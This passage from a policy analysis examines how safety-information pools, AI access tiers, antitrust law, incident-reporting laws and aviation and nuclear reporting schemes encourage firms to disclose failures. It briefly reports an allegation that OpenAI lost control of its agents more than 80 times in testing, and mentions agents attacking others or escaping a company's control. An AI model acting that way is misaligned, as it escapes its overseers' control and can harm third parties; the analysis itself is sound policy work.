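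The best-known penalties in the programme have been for leaks. In March 2012, code for attacking a newly fixed Windows flaw appeared online. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code seemed to match details the company had sent to MAPP members under a strict confidentiality agreement. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. Two months later, Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, for breaching the agreement. It did not discuss DPTech's customers, who presumably had to wait longer for protection after the removal.

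In 2021, Microsoft suspected that at least two other Chinese members had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. In 2025, hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed state-sponsored Chinese hackers and investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the flaws.

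According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), Microsoft restricted early access that July for members in any country that requires them to report flaws to the government. A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to do this within 48 hours. These members had been getting at least 24 hours' notice. Under the restrictions, they would receive only a general written description when the fix came out, without the code that demonstrates the flaw. Microsoft seems to have relaxed this slightly since then, as its current rules give them six hours' notice.

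The restriction affected at least a dozen Chinese companies, although Microsoft had not said that any of them had leaked the SharePoint flaws. A spokesperson mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft was acting on a risk that all these companies shared because of the law, and a company could regain access only by leaving the country. The restriction would therefore be useless for changing behaviour, but Microsoft's aim was to keep the details away from attackers.

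### OpenBSD and the Wi-Fi flaw

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Like developers of other software, they sometimes learn of a flaw under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date so that everyone affected can prepare a fix.

On 15 July 2017, a researcher told OpenBSD about serious weaknesses in WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. The provisional publication date was around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that it was discouraging for a volunteer to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. As a compromise, the researcher let OpenBSD release its fix without explaining what it was for.

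OpenBSD released its fix on 30 August. By then a coordination centre had become involved and the embargo had grown longer, so the public did not hear about the flaws until 16 October. For almost seven weeks, an attacker could have compared OpenBSD's old and new code, worked out what had been fixed and attacked phones and laptops that had no fix. The researcher later regretted letting OpenBSD patch early and decided to tell it about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

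This was a mild penalty, if it was one at all, since OpenBSD had permission for what it did. The project still gets a warning before the public does, but its developers have less time to write and test a fix, which could matter to OpenBSD's users if a flaw is complicated. One OpenBSD developer thought the embargo itself did harm, complaining that it had kept the public uninformed for at least four months.

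Unangst, also an OpenBSD developer, raises another problem with early notice. The internet company Cloudflare advertised that it heard about flaws in advance, which attracted more customers and so strengthened its claim to hear about the next one. Smaller companies could not compete, and their users had to wait. Withdrawing early notice would therefore be a useful penalty for a pool, because a firm that loses it may lose business too. But the pool would have to make sure that small firms could keep early notice by sharing what little they find.

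Microsoft's cases and OpenBSD's all concern members that leaked information, might leak it, or released a fix too early. None had withheld a finding. Cutting off a company that leaks removes a danger straight away, so everyone else becomes safer, though the company's own customers may lose some protection. Excluding a company for withholding findings protects nobody directly, and the public gains only if the penalty gets that company or others to share more. A leak can also leave evidence, like the markers in the 2012 code, which silence does not.

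### Restricted access to powerful AI models

AI developers now have graded access schemes of their own, for models that are good enough at hacking or biology to be dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme for each field.

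In June 2026, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic has since let individuals apply to the scheme too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
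| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. The higher tiers require more, including background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. An organisation that applies for one of the two higher tiers but qualifies only for a lower one gets access at that lower tier while the review continues. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary models.

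Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using the Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, exceeds its tier's user limit, all of its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The automatic suspension for overdue reports described earlier could work similarly.

OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's scheme, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

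Neither company appears to consider whether a customer has reported its own AI incidents. In October, Anthropic listed the factors that might lead it to turn an organisation down: the organisation's work, whether Anthropic can verify its identity, the legal environment it operates in, its customers and the tier it wants. The terms participants accept could also require them to notify Anthropic of some incidents, but the published grounds for a decision don't include an organisation's reporting record. OpenAI's scheme probably works the same way, if Liu's comparison is right.

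The closest thing to a reward for sharing is that a security firm can use a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, as one form of evidence to qualify for Red Team Access. This favours firms that have reported software flaws, which is different from admitting that their own AI agent attacked somebody. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report harmful outputs from Claude but doesn't make their access depend on it.

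An earlier condition of access discouraged sharing. Anthropic originally barred partners in Project Glasswing, its first restricted programme for Mythos, from telling outsiders about the software flaws they found with the model. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic lifted this restriction in May 2026 so that partners could inform other security teams, the maintainers of open-source software and the public.

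### If a reporting record counted

If Anthropic or OpenAI did start to consider reporting records, the threat of losing access would be stronger in some ways than a young pool's. The developer runs the model on its own computers or those of its cloud partners, so a customer has no copy to keep and can lose access at once. The best open-weight substitutes are some months behind. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain data on how they use the models, to detect misuse. That data might reveal some incidents that a customer had not reported, though only ones that involved Claude, and customers might object to this use of it.

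Basing access on a company's reporting record would also fit the purpose of these schemes. A company that hides its failures is arguably riskier to trust with a powerful hacking tool, because the developer may not hear about it if the tool escapes the company's control. That gives the developer a reason to restrict the company's access even if doing so doesn't make anyone else share their findings.

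Customers would need to know where to send their reports. A company might not want its AI supplier to judge its failures, and the supplier would have a conflict of interest in handling reports that blame its own model. It would make more sense for an independent pool to keep the record and tell the supplier only whether a customer was in good standing.

The danger to third parties would depend on which tier the developer cut. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure mostly belong in Defense Access, and losing it would leave them less able to investigate an attack. The developer could withdraw only Red Team Access, but this would also make the public somewhat less safe, because some test attacks find flaws before criminals do. The developer could also limit what a customer receives. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security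 Audits*, some users already get only certain results from Mythos, such as a description of a flaw or a patch for it. A company that lost direct use of the model could still get its software repaired that way.

Rewarding companies that share their findings would be safer than cutting off access for those that withhold them. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Companies with good reporting records could be reviewed first as a reward. Other applicants would wait a little longer, but nobody would have less protection than they have now.

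Either approach would mainly affect companies that use AI models built by others. OpenAI doesn't need Mythos to test its own systems, and Anthropic doesn't need GPT-6.2 Astra. Conditions on access could get a bank or a security firm to report what its agents did, but they would give the largest developers little reason to share their own findings.

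## May competitors lawfully shut a rival out of a shared pool?

Competition law leaves Anthropic fairly free to decide on its own who may use Mythos. Developers that jointly cut another developer off from a safety pool face a much stricter test, because they compete with the firm they are punishing.

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, such as group boycotts, in which several firms jointly refuse to deal with another. Suppose five developers expel a sixth for withholding a jailbreak. They may want it to share, but it may also have just halved its prices, and the other five will win some of its customers if its models become less safe. A judge can't easily tell which reason mattered more, so courts also look at how the exclusion affects competition.

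In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every business agreement restrains trade to some extent, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning a judge doesn't need to examine their effects. For everything else they use the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A firm that challenges its exclusion is far more likely to win if the court applies the *per se* rule.

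### The newspapers that pooled their news

The news pool in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) required its members to contribute. The publishers of more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP). Each had to send AP the news of its own district promptly, and received news from the other members, AP's reporters and foreign agencies. AP could not supply news to non-members, and members could not sell their local news to non-members.

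A newspaper that didn't compete with any AP member could join easily. If it competed with a member, that member could object. After an objection, the applicant had to win a majority vote, give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and pay 10% of what AP had collected since 1900 from members in the same field. A new morning paper in New York would have owed $1,432,142.73. AP could also expel a member for anything it considered harmful to the association, with no right of appeal.

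The government sued, and the Court held that these by-laws were illegal on their face. AP argued that its news wasn't indispensable, because newspapers could buy from other agencies and some managed without AP. The Court rejected this defence. A newspaper didn't have to show that it couldn't survive without AP, since being unable to buy from the largest news agency could seriously handicap it. The Court also quoted an earlier ruling that the Sherman Act cannot "be evaded by good motives". AI developers therefore can't justify a boycott just by saying they meant to make AI safer.

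The remedy was narrower than this reasoning might suggest. AP could still restrict its membership, as long as members had no power over the admission of their local competitors and AP ignored the effect on competition when judging applications. The Court didn't hold that the bans on supplying outsiders were illegal by themselves. The lower court had suspended them only until AP changed its admission rules, and the decision didn't end members' duty to send AP their news.

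A safety pool can probably require contributions and keep its findings confidential, but it runs a serious legal risk if it lets a firm's competitors decide whether to admit that firm. A rule against shielding offenders would add to the risk if it stopped members from sharing their own findings with an excluded firm, because the Associated Press's ban on selling news to outsiders was much the same.

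### The stationer that lost its rebate

AP's by-laws mainly kept newcomers out. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is closer to the penalty for withholding, because it involved a member that had allegedly failed to disclose information.

Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices, but only members received a share of its profits as a rebate. Pacific, a member since 1958, changed owners in 1977 without formally telling the directors, which apparently broke a by-law. The members voted to expel it the following year and gave it no explanation, notice or hearing.

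An appeals court decided that Pacific's expulsion from the cooperative without a fair procedure was illegal *per se*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that the rule of reason applies to such an expulsion unless the expelled firm shows that the group has market power, or exclusive access to something competitors need to compete effectively. Pacific had shown neither. It had received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year as a member, roughly 0.13% of its sales.

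The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the expulsion under the rule of reason, and did not declare the expulsion lawful.

It also held that a hearing doesn't make an illegal boycott lawful, nor does the lack of one make an otherwise legal expulsion illegal *per se*. In 1963, the Court had ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off a broker without notice or a hearing. But Congress had given exchanges a role in policing themselves, and the Court held that this protected them only if they acted fairly. AI developers have no comparable law to rely on.

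Part of the decision should help a safety pool. The Court accepted that cooperatives need to enforce reasonable rules, and that a disclosure rule could help Northwest check whether its members were creditworthy. A safety pool needs a contribution rule even more than Northwest needed its disclosure rule, because the pool has nothing to offer if nobody contributes.

Pacific claimed, however, that the other members had known about the change of owner all along and really wanted to punish it for running its own wholesale business. The Court said such a motive might be more troubling. If an expulsion isn't substantially related to the group's legitimate purposes, a court may infer that the members meant to harm a competitor. A court could draw that inference if a safety pool expelled a price-cutting rival for a lapse it had forgiven in other members.

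A pool cannot escape the law merely by reducing a firm's access instead of ending it. In a footnote, the Court warned that dealing with a firm on worse terms could also be illegal *per se* if it put the firm at a severe competitive disadvantage, so access tiers reduce the legal risk only if they harm the firm less than exclusion would.

### Europe's cases on shared databases

European authorities have dealt more directly with pools of information. The European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006) concerned a Spanish register that let lenders check how much applicants owed and whether they had repaid earlier loans. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged Spain's approval of the register, and Spain's supreme court asked the European court how to apply EU law.

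The European court ruled that such a register doesn't in principle restrict competition if it meets three conditions:

- The market is not highly concentrated. Where a few firms dominate, shared information can reveal their strategies to one another and make it easier for them to collude.
- The register doesn't identify the lenders, for the same reason.
- Lenders can use the register on terms that don't discriminate, either on paper or in practice. Otherwise some would know less about the risks of lending, and newcomers would find it harder to enter the market.

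A pool that fails one of these conditions can still qualify for an exemption if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions on the participating firms, and doesn't let them eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In Ireland, an insurers' association called Insurance Ireland ran a claims database, Insurance Link, which helped insurers judge how risky a driver was and set a price. The association's members covered 90% of the country's motor insurance market, according to The Irish Times' *EU accepts Insurance Ireland commitments to close cartel investigation* (2022). In 2021, the European Commission took the preliminary view that the association had arbitrarily delayed or in practice denied access to non-members, putting them at a disadvantage and making it harder for foreign insurers to enter the Irish market.

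The case was settled without a final ruling that the association had broken the law. Under the commitments described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Insurance Ireland* (2022), insurers no longer have to join the association to use the database. An independent officer handles applications under published criteria and a fixed timetable, and rejected applicants can appeal to an independent committee. Fees depend on costs and usage. The commitments last ten years, and a trustee monitors them. If the association breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without having to prove an infringement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Accepted commitments by Insurance Ireland regarding access conditions to data pooling system*.

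The case shows that an industry body whose members hold most of the market may have to open its data to outside firms. But the excluded insurers had not withheld anything from the database, so the case doesn't settle how the Commission would treat a penalty for free-riding.

### A pool run by the leading AI developers

Suppose the members of the Frontier Model Forum suspended one of the six for withholding findings, or refused to let a newcomer such as Mistral join the exchange. Neither a court nor the Commission appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the older cases are only a guide.

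In the United States, the excluded firm would try to show that the members had market power or controlled something it needed to compete. Market power looks plausible, since the Forum includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though much would depend on how the court defined the market. Showing that the firm needed the Forum's exchange would be difficult today, because Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all sell models without access to it. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason, and the members could argue that firms would share less without a penalty.

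That could change if banks and hospitals refused to buy from firms outside the pool. Exclusion would then deter far more firms, as it did among the lenders that lost borrowers to PayNet's members. But membership would also start to resemble a licence to sell. In its 1985 decision, the Supreme Court listed boycotts it had condemned *per se*, including one that denied a product a certification it needed.

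A safety pool would have difficulty meeting each of the three European conditions. A small number of companies build the most capable models, so the market may well count as highly concentrated. A report about a new model's dangerous capabilities could show recipients what a competitor is about to sell, even though the Forum limits how they may use the report. If only a few developers could have written a report, removing the sender's name may not hide who sent it.

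The condition on equal access affects contribution rules most directly. A rule that applies to every firm could still discriminate in practice. If each member had to report five new findings a quarter, a large developer could easily comply, while an honest small one might fail every time. Requiring every firm to run the same tests and share the results would be easier to defend.

### The stronger the penalty, the greater the legal risk

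Exclusion deters a firm most when the firm badly needs the pool, which is also when its legal complaint is strongest. A firm without a good substitute for the pool could more easily persuade a court that exclusion had left it unable to compete effectively. Excluding a firm that has a good substitute would carry little legal risk, but it would also do little to deter that firm.

Small developers are the least likely to have a good substitute for the pool, so they are probably the riskiest to exclude. A pool that enforced its rule only against them, because it needed its largest contributors too much to exclude them, would look even more like established companies protecting themselves.

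A penalty that does more harm to a firm doesn't necessarily do more harm to competition. The trial judge in the Northwest case distinguished a restraint of competition from "possible damage to the Plaintiff by being expelled". If an excluded developer has to hire ten more engineers to run its own tests, it has a reason to share next time, but its customers may notice no difference. A firm that can regain access by filing a report it should have filed anyway also has a weaker complaint than one that has lost access for good. A pool should therefore choose penalties that take up the firm's time and money without making its products worse, which would also protect the public.

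### Features that lower the risk

The cases point to several ways in which a safety pool could make exclusion easier to defend.

| Feature | What the pool would do | How it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open, objective criteria | Admit any developer that meets published conditions, and apply the same contribution rule to everyone | Members can't pick which competitors to admit or punish |
| Notice | Tell the firm what it failed to report and let it answer | The pool has a record of its reasons if the firm later calls them a pretext |
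| Independent administration | Have staff with no stake in any member's sales judge lapses and keep the record of who sent what | Competitors don't make the decision, and reports can circulate without names |
| Appeal | Let an outside panel reverse the decision | A mistake or a biased decision does less damage |
| A route back | Restore access once the firm has reported what it withheld | The harm to competition is limited, and the penalty clearly serves sharing |

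Notice and appeal don't make an illegal boycott legal under the Northwest decision, but they help a pool show that it enforced its rule for the stated reason.

Appeals weaken the threat of exclusion somewhat. Suppose an appeal takes two periods, or six months, and the firm keeps its access until the panel decides. With the figures from the first row of the earlier table of sharing costs, the highest cost the firm accepts falls from 4.9 to 4.7 if it must keep sharing during the appeal, and to 4.0 if it can withhold its findings. The pool should therefore require a firm to keep contributing while it appeals.

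### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Cooperation on safety can easily lead to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

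*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down collectively, but not to a company slowing down by itself. No court appears to have ruled on their claims by early December. The suit isn't about sharing findings or excluding anyone, but if public statements are enough to attract a lawsuit, a recorded vote to expel a competitor could easily attract one too.

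Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

Some lawyers and researchers think that uncertainty about the law already discourages useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released to the public. Antitrust concerns may be one reason companies don't go further. However, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers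 have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to create a narrow exemption for AI laboratories that share threat information, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

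Officials have been sceptical of the companies' requests, which go beyond sharing information. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the effort "moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the effort a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

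In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether competitors that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. The experts considered whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Excluding a firm from a pool differs from delaying a product, but guidance on exclusion would help too.

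Guidance may come from the Justice Department and the FTC, which are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The most useful addition for an AI pool would be an example of a contribution rule that the agencies would not challenge.

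The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a US antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that Congress could use the exemption as a model for AI. But Congress let the Act expire in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only for short periods. It is unclear whether the Act is still in force in December 2026, so a pool's members shouldn't count on the exemption.

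Even if the exemption is in force, it would protect only some of what a safety pool does. It covers information about cyber threats and defences, which might include a jailbreak but probably not a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act also specifies that it does not permit boycotts, so companies that could lawfully share findings under it would still have to defend excluding a competitor.

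## Does exclusion do better than fines, mandatory reporting or legal protection?

Developers that expel a competitor from a safety pool may have to defend themselves under competition law, while a government that fines the same company for hiding a failure does not. Governments can also encourage companies to admit failures by limiting how regulators or plaintiffs can use the admission.

The table compares exclusion with fines, mandatory reporting and legal protection. Fines and mandatory reporting appear together because a duty to report has little effect without a penalty for breaking it.

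| | Does it reach firms that never joined a pool? | What determines its size? | How does it affect candour? | Who pays when it is used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | No | What the firm gets from the pool | Firms may send trivial reports or stop looking for problems | The firm, its users and the other members |
| Mandatory reporting with fines | Yes, if the law covers them | The legislature | Firms may report only what the law demands | The firm, plus whoever funds the regulator |
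| Legal protection | Yes, if the law offers it to them | The legal risk it removes | Firms can be more open | Victims, if they lose the right to sue |

### What developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes developers of the most capable models report some incidents. The details of New York's law, the RAISE Act, come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

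| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly ones that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
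| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main advantage of a legal duty over exclusion is that it applies whether or not a developer belongs to a pool. For example, SB 53 covers xAI if it trains a model above the law's computing threshold, even if xAI stays out of the Frontier Model Forum.

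The laws still leave out many firms. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets fines only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law doesn't fine them if they don't. A bank that uses someone else's model has no duty to report under SB 53, but the draft SAFE exchange would accept it as a member and require it to report.

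The laws also set a high threshold for what counts as an incident. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Most jailbreaks and near misses fall well below that threshold, as the Hugging Face attack apparently did.

New York's deadline is harder to avoid than California's. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. It can still avoid learning the facts, although both states require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

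A report to a regulator may never reach other developers. California can pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, it must also publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents in an annual report. An annual report may help lawmakers, but it comes too late to help a developer block a jailbreak that attackers are using this week. GovAI recommends that governments require developers to plan fixes for their failures, check that developers carry out those plans, and ensure that other firms learn the lessons.

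*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is mainly meant to give policymakers evidence about AI risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check those disclosures. The approach has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

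### Are the fines large enough?

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. If the fine were its only concern, it would save money by hiding the incident and paying California's maximum fine, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if regulators had more than about a one in 30 chance of finding out.

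Besides risking a fine, a developer that hides an incident can make a later lawsuit worse for itself. SB 53 also separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that hides an incident and then publicly denies it could face two penalties.

Lawmakers originally proposed much larger fines. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that cut the maximum fine from $10 million. New York's proposed fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

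A fine can be set without regard to how much a firm needs the pool, so a high enough fine deters a large laboratory with a good alternative to the pool as much as one with none. Fining a company also doesn't leave its users without warnings. New York is also making the industry pay for enforcement through fees on developers, which fund the new office that administers the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

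As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models. The EU's rules took effect in August 2025, but the AI Act did not let the European Commission fine developers under them until August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

However, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The front page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is asking for civil penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change how it operates, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

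### How NASA gets pilots to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed it. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

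In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for the draft SAFE exchange.

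The system keeps pilots' identities confidential. NASA's analysts can call a pilot for more details, but they remove the pilot's name and other identifying information before adding the report to the database. The FAA also may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The second is limited immunity. The FAA may learn of a violation in some other way, such as from an air traffic controller. It can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

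- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the system. It's harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports of one problem may only mean that more people are reporting it.

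Pilots report partly because the FAA might punish them if they don't. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, and a report to NASA is an easy way to guard against a penalty. Immunity would matter much less to a pilot whom nobody could catch. An AI company is in roughly that position when only a few employees know about a near miss.

A pilot can also report without anyone's permission, while an engineer at an AI company usually has to persuade managers and lawyers. The FAA can waive its own penalties, which are what many pilots fear most, but an AI company also has to worry about lawsuits from customers, victims and state attorneys general.

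### Could a safe harbour do the same for AI companies?

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports of AI incidents. Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The draft SAFE exchange has no formal safe harbour, and its organisers could offer only limited protection themselves, because a private body can't stop a state from suing.

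SB 53 already gives companies a little protection by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. But a plaintiff can still demand the same facts from the company in a lawsuit.

A broader safe harbour could prevent victims from recovering their losses from a company that reports an incident. If OpenAI had been immune from lawsuits because it reported the July attack promptly, Hugging Face might have had to bear all its own costs. A government could avoid this by waiving only its own fines, or by letting plaintiffs sue but not use the report itself as evidence.

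Near misses are the best place to start with legal protection. They have no victims who need compensation, so the public loses little by protecting them. They are also the findings that a pool is least likely to discover. In the earlier example, a firm with a 1% chance of detection would share a finding only if the cost of sharing was no more than 0.5, so it would withhold a near miss that cost 2 to share. If confidentiality and legal protection cut that cost to 0.4, even this weak threat of exclusion would be enough to make the firm share.

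### Does punishment drive findings underground?

Many people who run reporting systems worry that punishment makes companies hide their failures. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies will limit what they share reflects this worry, as does NASA's role in aviation safety reporting.

According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is now using that admission against the company in a lawsuit. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not counting such incidents is safer.

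But the same complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI revealed little even under legal pressure. It might have revealed more if promised protection, and nothing if the state couldn't demand answers.

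Legal protection also does not deter a firm that prefers to free-ride. In the six-firm example, if a safe harbour halves what a firm loses by sharing, from 2 to 1, the firm is still better off by 1 if it withholds. Some of that loss comes from helping competitors, and no safe harbour can remove that part.

Legal protection wasn't enough to fill AIS, the US government's exchange for cyber threat indicators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for sharing indicators properly, yet few participants sent any, though some may have had none to send.

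Legal protection is needed for companies that would share their findings if they weren't afraid of a lawsuit, and penalties are needed for those that would keep quiet anyway. Penalizing a company for hiding a failure also has a different effect from penalizing it for the failure itself. Under the FAA's rules, for example, a pilot who reports an honest mistake keeps a clean licence, while one who stays silent risks losing it.

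### The nuclear operators' institute

Exclusion is a stronger threat when a firm would lose more than information. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, shows how this can work.

The Three Mile Island accident began with a valve that stuck open and operators who misunderstood what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned the lesson. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now collects reports of such events and sends the lessons to all its members. It also inspects and grades each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but company chiefs hear how their plants compare with others.

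Every US nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and leaving would be very difficult. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to insure their plants against damage. A company that left INPO would therefore have to find expensive cover elsewhere and explain itself to the commission, which can shut its reactors.

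INPO has sometimes needed help from the regulator, the NRC. It had warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's leadership, and its president and chairman both left in 1988. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company couldn't restart its reactors without the NRC's approval.

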